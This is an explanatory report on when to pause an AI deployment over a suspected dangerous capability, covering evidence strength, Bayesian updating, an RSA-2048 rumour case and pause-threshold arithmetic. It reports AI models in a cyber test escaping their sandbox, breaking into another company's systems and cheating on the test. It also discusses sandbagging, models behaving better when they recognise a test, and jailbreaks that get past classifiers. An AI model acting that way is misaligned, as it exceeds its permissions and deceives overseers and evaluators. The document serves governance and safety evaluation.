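# When to pause an AI deployment because a dangerous capability is suspected but unproven

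## What is being decided, and by whom

In AI governance, a pause is a temporary stop or restriction on a model's release, its use, or its operation inside the company that built it, meant to last until a stated question is answered. The difficult cases tend to begin when a model is already in service and someone reports that it can do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or coaching a novice through making a pathogen. No one is known to have been harmed. Checking the report will take days or weeks, and during this verification window the model keeps answering requests unless somebody stops it.

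*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Officials may impose ineffective or harmful measures if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Regulators usually face this dilemma over years, but a pause shortens that to about two weeks. When the US government restricted the model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a report of a suspected dangerous capability, the developer and officials spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

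### Four things a warning can mean

"This model is dangerous" may refer to what the model can do, what it tends to do, what its safeguards let through, or what people have done with it. These meanings are easy to confuse, and evidence for one can be nearly useless for establishing another.

Bengio and colleagues define capability as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because the same model does more with better tools, more time and a tester who knows how to ask. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. Success shows that the model has the ability, but after a failure it is hard to tell whether the ability is missing or the testers fell short. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of an international meeting of AI safety scientists,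 states that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Many decisions therefore concern a suspected capability, one for which there is some evidence but which nobody has confirmed or ruled out.

Tendency (the technical literature prefers "propensity") is what a model is inclined to do with the abilities it has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that an obedient model may help a criminal, and a disobedient one may break rules while trying to be useful. Dangerous capability and dangerous tendency appeared together in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The distinction affects what a pause has to cover. If the worry is capability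 alone, a developer can keep the model available to users it trusts. That helps much less if the worry is tendency, because the model may cause harm without any user asking it to.

Safeguards are the measures that stop people from using a dangerous ability: training the model to refuse, limits on access, monitoring, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the suspect ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model so that these measures fail. How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the developer chose to block. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, to be surer of catching the harmful ones, so a user can get past a classifier without getting anything dangerous. Anthropic calls these jailbreaks minor and separates them from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which release one specific dangerous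 behaviour, and universal ones, which release a whole class. It put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in the minor group. These categories are useful whoever applies them, but Anthropic's grading of its own case deserves some suspicion because it had a product offline at the time.

Jailbreaks are also routine. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the think tank CNAS, reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune. If a working jailbreak were reason enough for a pause, hardly any model would stay deployed for long, so the decision should depend on what capability the jailbreak exposes.

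Another kind of evidence is use, meaning what people have actually done with the model. It comes from logs, incident reports and victims. There is none in the situation described above, but that is weak reassurance about a model three days old, and weaker still about one that people run on their own machines, where nobody keeps a central log. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, so there are people willing to misuse such a model.

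Deliberate misuse causes harm only if the model has the dangerous capability, its safeguards fail, and someone takes advantage. A warning usually concerns one of these conditions. The report behind the Fable 5 order was about safeguards, whereas OpenAI's alarm in August 2026 over Astra, a model it had not yet released, was about capability. Evidence that resolves one of these concerns may not resolve the other.

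### Dangerous compared with what

A model matters to an attacker only for what it adds to the tools he already has, which is its marginal capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy under which one developer tracks a risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that without advanced AI it could not be caused at that scale, by that actor or at that cost.

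CSIS pictures the harm as a gate that an attacker reaches by ladder. A state laboratory arrives with most of the rungs in place and a novice with few, and the model supplies some of the missing ones. The same answer can therefore be trivial to one person and decisive for another. Researchers measure the addition with uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have, say, only the internet. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Yet in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. The two findings are compatible. The models supplied the written rung, and the participants still needed hands that knew what they were doing. (Later models may do better; that trial cannot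 settle it either way.)

The baseline also changes over time. In a later post that drafts a scale for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model into finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, this would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour from the model provides no gain and the grading stops there. Exclusive abilities also do not stay exclusive for long. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put freely downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

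Developers try to set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards become necessary. For example, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one way for a model to reach the company's "Critical" level is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Twelve companies had published policies for assessing and containing severe risks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

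Tests seldom rule out a dangerous capability, so developers also classify models as a precaution, treating a model as above a danger threshold when they cannot show that it is below it. The *International AI Safety Report* records that several developers did this in 2025 over biological weapons and, instead of pausing, released the models with extra safeguards.

### Released, internal and downloadable models

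The familiar case is external release, where customers send requests to a model running on computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can restrict or withdraw access at short notice.

A developer trains, tests and uses a model internally before any customer sees it, so holding back the release does not address dangers that arise during that work. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation. When OpenAI paused the internal Astra activities that did not yet meet its tightened security requirements, there was no public release to halt.

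A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Once they are published, nobody can recall them. Anyone who downloads them can run a copy on private hardware, remove the safeguards and ignore the developer. The developer can take down the download page, but this doesn't remove existing copies, so a pause on weights has to come before publication to achieve much.

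DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for publishing its weights, built this difference into a policy of December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company assesses downloadable models separately from its website and API service. It tests candidates for download without the service's safeguards, because anyone who downloads them could run them that way. The business magazine Inc. Russia adds that withholding the weights need not cancel the commercial release. A host can monitor requests and update its safeguards, but it loses most of that control once the weights are published.

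### The two errors, and who pays for them

Pausing a harmless model takes away a tool that customers have built their work around, and the developer loses revenue. Security staff who use the model to find holes in their own systems lose it too, so those holes stay open longer. CSIS argues on these grounds against heavy restriction of cyber-capable AI, and for getting it to defenders before attackers have it. A developer that has been through a needless shutdown may also be less willing to share its doubts next time. Narrower measures have drawbacks too. Anthropic responded to the Fable 5 report with a new classifier, and admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

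If the model is dangerous and stays deployed, much of the harm falls on people who never chose to use it, such as the patients of a hospital whose network goes down. The developer also suffers, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but its losses are far smaller than the total harm.

Whoever decides rarely bears the consequences of both possible mistakes, pausing needlessly and failing to pause when the danger is real. A developer loses sales as soon as it pauses, and competition can push it to put speed ahead of managing risk, as Bengio and colleagues note. An official will have to answer for a disaster he could have prevented, but hardly at all for the work other people lose in a needless three-week pause, though a government worried about falling behind a rival country may lean the developer's way. These incentives don't show that a particular decision is wrong, but they are a reason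 for more skepticism when a developer is confident that a pause is unnecessary or an official is confident that one is needed.

### Who can decide, and what each can see

The developer has the most information, including test results, usage logs and access to the model with its safeguards off. It can also retrain a classifier, close accounts or withdraw the model altogether. But it knows less about the attackers, and it has reasons not to share what it knows. Reports from outside may also reach it slowly. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which researchers report security flaws, so someone who finds a serious one may have no regular way to report it.

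A cloud host runs models on its own machines for its own customers, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Anthropic's models, and it can cut those customers off. If a model's weights are published, the host may be the only party that can cut off access, and only to the copies it runs. A host can see its accounts and traffic but doesn't automatically see the developer's internal tests. It can also be the first to find a problem, as when Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues divide responsibility for AI agents, which act on other computer systems with little supervision, among developers, the businesses that deploy the agents, cloud platforms and the open-source community. They conclude that none of these groups can ensure safety alone.

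Governments may know who is planning an attack and what those people already possess, which is the half of marginal capability that a developer mostly has to guess. Official testers such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can examine models from several companies. But a government depends on the developer for logs and for early access, and its legal powers are patchy:

- In the United States, the Fable 5 order rested on export controls, which no administration had used to restrict an AI model before, according to CNAS. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill, introduced after the Hugging Face break-in, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. There is also a federal framework that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*,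 treats as licensing in all but name. In mid-October 2026 the administration had still not released its text, and outsiders could not tell which models it covers.
- California has no power of this kind. In November 2026 the governor's administration proposed one, for use on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. The legislature would have to pass it.
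- In the European Union, the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act date from 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the larger report of that name.

Anthropic complains that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It has a stake in the matter, but it seems to be right on this point.

### The questions, in order

CNAS proposes that the US government receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate its severity before choosing a response. The same steps work for other kinds of warning, with a few additions.

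1. What exactly does the report claim? It may concern a capability, a tendency, a gap in the safeguards or actual use, and each calls for different evidence.
2. Has anyone besides the person who reported it reproduced the finding?
3. Could the same attacker do the same thing with tools he already has? If so, pausing this model protects almost nobody.
4. If the report is true, how bad is the harm, could anyone undo it, and could it arrive before the checking is finished? Where it could, this question has to jump the queue, and the decision-maker has to answer it on the assumption that the report is correct.
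5. Did the developer commit itself in advance to act at this point?
6. What is the narrowest measure that removes the danger while the checks run, and who is able to carry it out? For weights that are already public, there may be no such person.
7. What finding, or what new safeguard, will end the pause? An order that leaves this blank is temporary in name only.

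## Judging how strong the evidence is

Evidence for a suspected capability can be anything from gossip to a randomised experiment. The weak kinds usually arrive first because they take little effort to produce, and a decision-maker may have nothing else for the first few days. The evidence here is ordered only roughly from weak to strong. For example, if the worry is about one particular attack, a careful reproduction of that attack can be stronger evidence than an average score over several hundred test questions.

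### From rumour to controlled trial

A rumour is a claim that nobody can trace to an eyewitness. It can help investigators decide where to look and whom to ask. Its wording is unreliable because qualifications drop out as people retell it. Five people who heard it from the same colleague can also be mistaken for five independent witnesses.

A verbal report comes from a named person who was there, such as a tester who phones the developer. The developer can ask the tester which version of the model he used, what he typed and what the model returned. The usual problem is that the tester mixes what he saw with what he concluded. If he says "It wrote a working exploit" (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), he may mean that he ran the code and got into a machine, or only that the code looked convincing.

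A transcript lets other people read the exchange, and a genuine one proves that the model produced those words once. It may leave out any earlier failed attempts, or the tools and background instructions the tester set up. Sometimes the user supplied the difficult part in the question. Someone still has to judge whether the answer is correct, because language models write wrong laboratory protocols as fluently as right ones.

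If a second team follows the written steps and gets the same behaviour, the original result is unlikely to be forged or a fluke. But a team that reuses the first team's scripts and scoring will also repeat any mistakes in them, and even an honest reproduction doesn't show whether the behaviour matters.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard marking, test a wider range of tasks than a single attack and allow comparison between models. However, their scores can be too high or too low. Contamination, where the questions or answers were in the training data, inflates the score because the model can repeat solutions it could not have worked out. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested for this using new problems in the style of a popular arithmetic test. Several families of models did worse on the new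 problems, though the leading models hardly did. Faulty marking or a poor set-up can lower the score. Even an accurate score only measures performance on tidy tasks with known answers, unlike an attack on a hospital's network.

In an expert-led test, specialists spend days with the model on current software or a replica of a real network. This comes closest to what a capable attacker would do, and it can show whether the model completes a whole operation or stalls halfway. But the result depends on the specialists' skill, since a brilliant one may have done the hard part himself and a mediocre one may have missed what the model could do. These tests seldom include enough targets to estimate a success rate, and a replica network often has no staff watching for intruders.

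A controlled uplift study randomly assigns human participants to work with or without the model. It is the most direct way to measure marginal capability, but it is slow, so the model may be a generation old when the results appear. The volunteers are not determined criminals, and for ethical reasons they must work on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. If the sample is small, a finding of "no significant difference" can be compatible with a fairly large effect. Such a trial rarely fits into a two-week verification window, so most pause decisions have to rest on reproductions, benchmarks and whatever expert testing can be done in time.

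All of these tests need a label showing whether the safeguards were on. Testers rightly switch safeguards off to measure a model's full ability, but the results are then a poor guide to what a paying customer can get from it. A tester may also wrongly record that a model cannot do a task when it only refused.

### Two checks that are quick to run

Trying to reproduce the reported result can take only hours. The developer gives the written steps to people with no stake in the outcome, who use new accounts and the same version of the model. They count every attempt, because "7 out of 20" is far more informative than "it worked". An expert who does not know which model produced which answer then judges whether the output would be useful. If every attempt fails, the person who made the report should watch a run, since a changed setting is often the reason.

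The other check is for marginal capability. The developer gives the same task to weaker models that anyone can already use, including older ones and ones that people can download. (This comparison became part of the argument over Fable 5.)

A comparison between a strong model and a weaker one is easy to rig, sometimes by accident. Suppose the strong model searched a million lines of code and found a flaw. A tester who then shows a weaker model the twenty lines that contain it has removed the hard part, so the weaker model's success is nearly meaningless. All models should start from the same place, with the same tools and budget. Success rates also matter, because a model that succeeds once in 200 tries is a much worse tool than one that succeeds every time. A weaker model that matches the strong one on one example may still fail on the next ten.

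### Putting numbers on a suspicion

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the suspicion is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change how confident we are in the suspicion, however dramatic the evidence is.

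A decision-maker might suspect that a new model lets attackers break into systems they could not otherwise enter. Before any report comes in, the decision-maker estimates the probability at 2%, perhaps because about one in fifty such suspicions has turned out to be right. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones.

| What arrives | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
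|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| A report from a tester | 5 | 5 to 49 | about 9% |
| An independent replication | 10 | 50 to 49 | about 50% |
| Weaker models do the same | 0.1 | 5 to 49 | about 9% |

The tester's report is five times as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false, but the suspicion is still probably false because false alarms were much more common to begin with. The replication is stronger evidence because it nearly rules out error and invention. The main innocent explanation left is that the model really does this but other models do too, which the comparison with weaker models tests. If the weaker models also do it, that result can cancel the whole effect of the replication, though it does not reduce the probability to zero, since they may have had an easier version of the task.

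Most disagreement will be about the starting figure, or prior. The same report and replication raise a prior of 10% to about 85%, and a prior of 0.2% to about 9%. No formula settles which prior is right, but writing the numbers down lets two officials who disagree find out whether they differ over the tester's reliability or over how often such alarms are true. Whether 9% is enough to act on depends on the size of the harm.

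The multiplication is valid only if each ratio takes account of the evidence already counted. Suppose a newspaper prints the tester's claim, a senator quotes the newspaper, and two rival companies quote the senator. If none of them checked the claim, they would have repeated it just as readily had it been false, so each repetition has a ratio of 1. Someone who treats them as four independent reports, each with a ratio of 5, multiplies the original odds of 5 to 49 by another 625 and ends up more than 98% certain on the word of one tester. Before counting reports, a decision-maker should therefore trace each one back to someone who ran the model.

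### Why a clean test proves little

Suppose testers try an attack 30 times and it never works. If the model's true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which here is 9.5%. So the test is compatible with a model that succeeds almost one time in ten.

After 300 trials without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a success. An attacker who can automate his requests can succeed even at a low rate. At 1% per attempt, he has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries and about a 95% chance in 300.

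Real tests usually provide weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because the trials are not independent. Thirty attempts at each of ten targets make 300 trials, but if the model either can or cannot handle a given target, the repeats add little, and the bound is closer to the 26% bound for ten trials. The bound also applies only to the tools, time and prompts that the testers used.

Successes are also hard to interpret without knowing how many attacks were tried, because outsiders cannot tell a model that breaks one scheme in three from one that breaks one in a thousand. Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, has called on AI companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

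Bayes' rule also shows how much a clean test result should lower the probability that a model has a dangerous capability. Suppose that probability is 50%, and a test would catch the capability 80% of the time if it were there, with no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the probability to about 17%. If the test would catch the capability only 30% of the time, the same result lowers the probability only to about 41%. The size of the drop therefore depends mostly on how hard the testers tried to find the capability.

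### Elicitation gaps

An elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do with better handling. It can be large and cheap to close. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed additions that developers make after the main training, such as tools, better prompting and programs that let a model work in steps. Most of those measured improved results on the relevant benchmark more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning involved (further training on a small set of examples) typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

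The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports tests of seven models attacking two simulated networks, one of which required 32 steps to take over. The testers varied how many tokens, or fragments of words, a model could process in each attempt. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This required no extra skill from the person running the attack, only a larger budget. A test that stops at 10 million tokens can therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with the same model and a higher limit.

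*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could hide an ability even from testers who try hard to find it. The researchers trained models to perform like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the full ability without it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough. This is encouraging, but only if someone can supply good demonstrations. Fine-tuning was less reliable without them, and none exist for an attack that no human knows how to carry out.

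### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured it with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. A model's score was the probability that it ranked a random test item as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Those models are old now, and there is little reason to expect later ones to be worse at it.

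Recognising a test spoils the result only if the model then behaves differently, and there is some evidence that this happens. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied covert actions, such as quietly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. Special training reduced these in OpenAI's o3 from 13% of cases to 0.4%. But they also found that o3 acted covertly less often when its written reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from o3 behaving better because it thought it was being tested.

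The possibility that a model recognizes a test mainly weakens evidence about how it tends to behave. A model that completes an attack in a test has shown that it can, whether or not it thought the situation was real. Evidence that a model can't do something is more vulnerable, because the model could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can reduce this risk by making tests resemble ordinary work, reading the model's written reasoning, and fine-tuning the model on the task to see whether its score jumps.

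### The RSA-2048 rumour

In the last week of November 2026, many people came to believe that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, the encryption that protects much of online banking and the web. The facts came out within days, so we can now see which evidence deserved any weight.

RSA relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product, which for RSA-2048 has 617 digits. The rumour was about "factoring in P", a method whose running time grows only moderately as the numbers get longer. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, points out that even a proven method of this kind could be too slow to break real keys.

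The prior for claims to have broken RSA encryption should be low. Schneier (2023) wrote in *Breaking RSA with a Quantum Computer* that cryptographers receive "breakthroughs" from outsiders several times a year, and that this is why the RSA Factoring Challenge publishes numbers anyone can use to prove a new method. A claimant's good reputation has not been a reliable guide either. In 2021 Claus Peter Schnorr, a distinguished German cryptographer, claimed to have destroyed RSA. Drehling reported in *Verschlüsselung* at the time that Schnorr had run his method only on fairly small numbers, when others had already factored a 795-bit key by known means. A Chinese team that built on Schnorr's idea factored a 48-bit number and projected from there to 2048 bits. Specialists quoted in Tech Monitor's *Have Chinese scientists really cracked RSA encryption with a quantum computer?* said the method would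 not scale. In November 2023 a researcher announced that he could break RSA-2048 on a smartphone. Tom's Hardware's *Scientist Claims Quantum RSA-2048 Encryption Cracking Breakthrough* called the claim spurious.

In 2026 there were reasons to start with a somewhat higher estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic had been announcing proofs of famous mathematical conjectures. In September, Anthropic engineer Steve Weis used Claude to help factor RSA-896, a smaller challenge number. The work took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips and produced no faster factoring method, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

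The most visible early source was Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who used to work at OpenAI. On 24 November he commented on his blog that he had heard "many, many rumors" that one or both companies had factoring in P, but that he did not know how much to believe and the story might have changed in the telling. He later struck the comment out and asked people not to cite it as confirmation. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) quotes him as writing on 27 November that he had specific information about a coming breakthrough in theoretical code-breaking, and that it would not put systems in use in immediate danger. The second statement was better evidence than the first, and it was evidence against a practical break of RSA.

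On 28 November, an app developer, Franz Bruckhoff, posted that he had heard that a frontier laboratory had cracked 2048-bit RSA. Elon Musk replied the next day that he had "heard this from a few people". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports both posts, and nobody in its account claimed to have seen a factored key. Musk's remark sounded like confirmation from several sources, but he did not name them or say how they knew, so it may have had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

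At least one news report then treated official interest in the rumour as evidence for it. On 30 November the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, said that its cryptographers were reviewing the matter intensively and that it would give no assessment until they had finished (Hindustan Times, *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked*, 2026). A careful agency would open such a review whether the rumour was true or false. Yet *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) carried a headline saying that the agency "warns RSA may have been cracked", although the article itself reported only that the agency was reviewing claims.

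Meanwhile, 21 cryptographers from universities and industry had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on how to disclose advances in code-breaking and warn those affected. Weis posted a link to its website on 29 November, and by midday the post had more than 1.9 million views. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that he then wrote that the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not an announcement of any sort. The same day, the organiser of a cryptography workshop at MIT fed the rumors by changing the title of a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion".

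These clues showed that something was coming, but not that it was about RSA, because a lesser result would have produced the same review group and the same nervous organiser. Suppose a reader had started with a 1-in-1,000 chance of an RSA break and a 1-in-5 chance of some lesser cryptographic result. If the clues convinced him that one of the two existed but fitted both equally well, he should have put the RSA break at about 0.5%. Evidence for a suspicion has to fit it better than the closest alternative, and much of the online discussion compared an RSA break only with no result at all.

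On 30 November a cryptographer named Nadim Kobeissi said that he had a copy of Anthropic's result and that it "does not concern RSA". To let people check later that he had the paper, he published a hash of its title, a string computed from the words that does not reveal them. Within an hour someone else posted a title that produced the same string. The title mentioned quantum algorithms and lattices but not factoring. Because anyone could verify the match, the title was better evidence than anything that had gone viral over the weekend.

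Anthropic published four papers produced with unreleased Claude models. One describes how a quantum computer could attack problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two American encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on such problems being hard, and governments chose them to protect data from future quantum computers. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the new method beats earlier ones only in theory. At the sizes in actual use, it is far slower than earlier attacks, which were already too slow to be a practical threat. The review group estimated that it would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations and called it "galactic". Anthropic said the work made it somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. The other three papers strengthened confidence in a slower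 alternative.

The rumour was right that an AI company had an unpublished result about encryption. It was wrong about the encryption method, since the papers concern lattices rather than the factoring behind RSA, and about the machine, since the attack needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. It also described a working break, when the result only reduced long-term confidence in the method. Independent experts, including Müller-Quade, Jager and colleagues (2026) in *Gerüchte um Verschlüsselung*, saw no immediate danger. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) records that on 2 December eight companies backed US guidance to move faster to the post-quantum standards, which suggests they did not expect those standards to be broken soon.

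The company's silence probably made things worse. Ciaran Martin, a former official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the affair "a clown show" because the laboratories said nothing. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the rumours, which does not prove a motive but does not help its credibility. The company also had an ordinary reason to wait, since it had given drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and they needed time to read them. Still, saying that the work did not concern RSA would have revealed very little.

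Anthropic had handled an earlier result better. In July 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, another of its models, had found a faster attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that nobody yet used. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2^64 to 2^38, roughly a 67-million-fold reduction, while the larger versions remained impractical to attack. Other people could check the claim by generating new HAWK-256 keys and testing the attack on them. HAWK's designers later withdrew the scheme.

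## Weighing severity, imminence and reversibility

Whether to pause depends on how likely it is that the model has the dangerous capability, how bad the harm would be, how soon it could come, whether anyone could repair it, and what would be lost by pausing. A 0.5% chance that somebody could use a model to break the encryption most banks rely on is far more alarming than a 50% chance that the model writes slightly better spam.

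### The probability at which a pause pays

Suppose a developer is considering pausing a model for one day. The pause costs *c* in lost revenue and work that customers cannot do, whether or not the model has the suspected capability.

If the suspicion is true and the model stays in service, the day brings an expected harm *h*. Nothing happens on most days, so *h* is an average: a 0.1% chance of a $50 billion loss counts as $50 million. A pause prevents only a share *a* of this harm, because some attackers will switch to other tools. And people could have undone a share *r* of the harm afterwards, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent transfer, so the formula gives no credit for preventing that part. If the suspicion is true, then, a day's pause saves *a* × *h* × (1 − *r*). With *p* as the probability that it is true, the pause pays on average when

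p × a × h × (1 − r) > c

Dividing both sides by everything except *p* gives the threshold:

p* = c / (a × h × (1 − r))

The rule is to pause when *p* is above p*. The numbers below are invented. They are all for a loss that has a 0.1% daily chance of happening if the suspicion is true and that nobody can undo (*r* = 0).

| Case | Daily cost of pausing | Possible loss | Expected daily harm | Share prevented | p* |
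|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large loss | $20 million | $50 billion | $50 million | 0.5 | 80% |
| Vast loss | $20 million | $1 trillion | $1 billion | 0.5 | 4% |
| Vast loss, but others offer the capability | $20 million | $1 trillion | $1 billion | 0.01 | 200% |

In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the tester's report raised the probability of a dangerous capability to about 9%, and an independent replication raised it to about 50%. Neither probability justifies a pause if the possible loss is $50 billion, but the tester's report alone is enough if the possible loss is $1 trillion. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, however, a pause costs $20 million a day to prevent $10 million of expected harm. The threshold is then above 100%, which means that the pause would cost more than it saves even if everyone were certain that the model was dangerous.

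Reversibility works in the same way. If people could undo half of the $1 trillion loss, the threshold would double from 4% to 8%.

Assessors can easily count the effect of other available models twice. If the suspicion is that this model lets attackers do something they could not do before, *p* already accounts for other tools, and a tester who finds that weaker models do the same should lower *p*. If the suspicion is only that this model can do it, the comparison belongs in *a*. Someone who lowers both because of one comparison will be far too reluctant to pause.

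The formula expresses every cost in dollars. Someone who objects to pricing deaths can count them directly, but still has to say how much disruption they would accept to prevent one, which is the same judgement in different units.

### Imminence

Expected daily harm is severity, the size of the loss, multiplied by imminence, the chance that the loss happens on a given day. For a pause that lasts only until someone has checked the evidence, the relevant harm is what could happen during the check. At a daily chance of 0.1%, the chance of the loss during a two-week check is about 1.4%. If all the harm would come later, the developer could leave the model running during the check and withdraw it if the capability is confirmed.

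That reasoning is incomplete, because an attacker can get what he needs from a model long before he uses it. Someone who obtains a working pathogen design in the first week may not release anything until the following year, and shutting the model down in the third week will not take the design away from him. So *h* should include any harm that becomes unavoidable during the window, even if the damage appears much later.

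The length of the pause drops out of the formula if the daily figures stay constant, since a fourteen-day pause multiplies both the cost and the harm prevented by fourteen. In practice the figures change. Customers who can manage without a model for a weekend will sign with a competitor after a month, which raises *c*. Attackers need time to hear about a jailbreak and build something with it, so *h* may start low and jump once the method is public. It can therefore be sensible to finish a six-hour check before deciding whether to pause if only the tester knows the method, but probably not if somebody posted it on a forum that morning.

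The decision-maker can also repeat the calculation each day as evidence arrives. If a suspected capability could cause a $1 trillion loss, a 9% probability that it exists justifies a pause. If an attempt to replicate the capability then fails, and failure is ten times as likely when the capability is absent, the probability falls to about 1% and the model can return to service.

### Steps that nobody can take back

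A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot reverse that decision after checking for the suspected capability. It therefore has to count all the harm that would ever follow from publication, so even a distant harm can justify waiting.

Suppose that publishing the weights is worth $2 billion if the model is harmless and costs $10 billion, after subtracting the benefits, if it is dangerous. The probability that it is dangerous is 10%. A month of testing would settle the question, and the delay would cost $50 million. (These numbers are invented too.)

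- Publishing now is worth 0.9 × $2 billion − 0.1 × $10 billion, or $0.8 billion.
- Testing for a month, and publishing only if the model is harmless, is worth 0.9 × $2 billion − $0.05 billion, or $1.75 billion.

Publishing now has a positive expected value, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but it is still a mistake because waiting is worth more than twice as much. Apart from any discount for time, the answer would be the same even if all $10 billion of harm were five years away.

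Now suppose the developer offers the same model only as a hosted service, and the harm would build up evenly over five years. If the tests go badly, the developer withdraws the model after a month, when it has done a sixtieth of the damage, or about $167 million. Releasing at once is then worth about $1.78 billion, slightly more than waiting. The suspicion and the test are the same as before, but releasing at once is now the better choice because the developer can withdraw the model.

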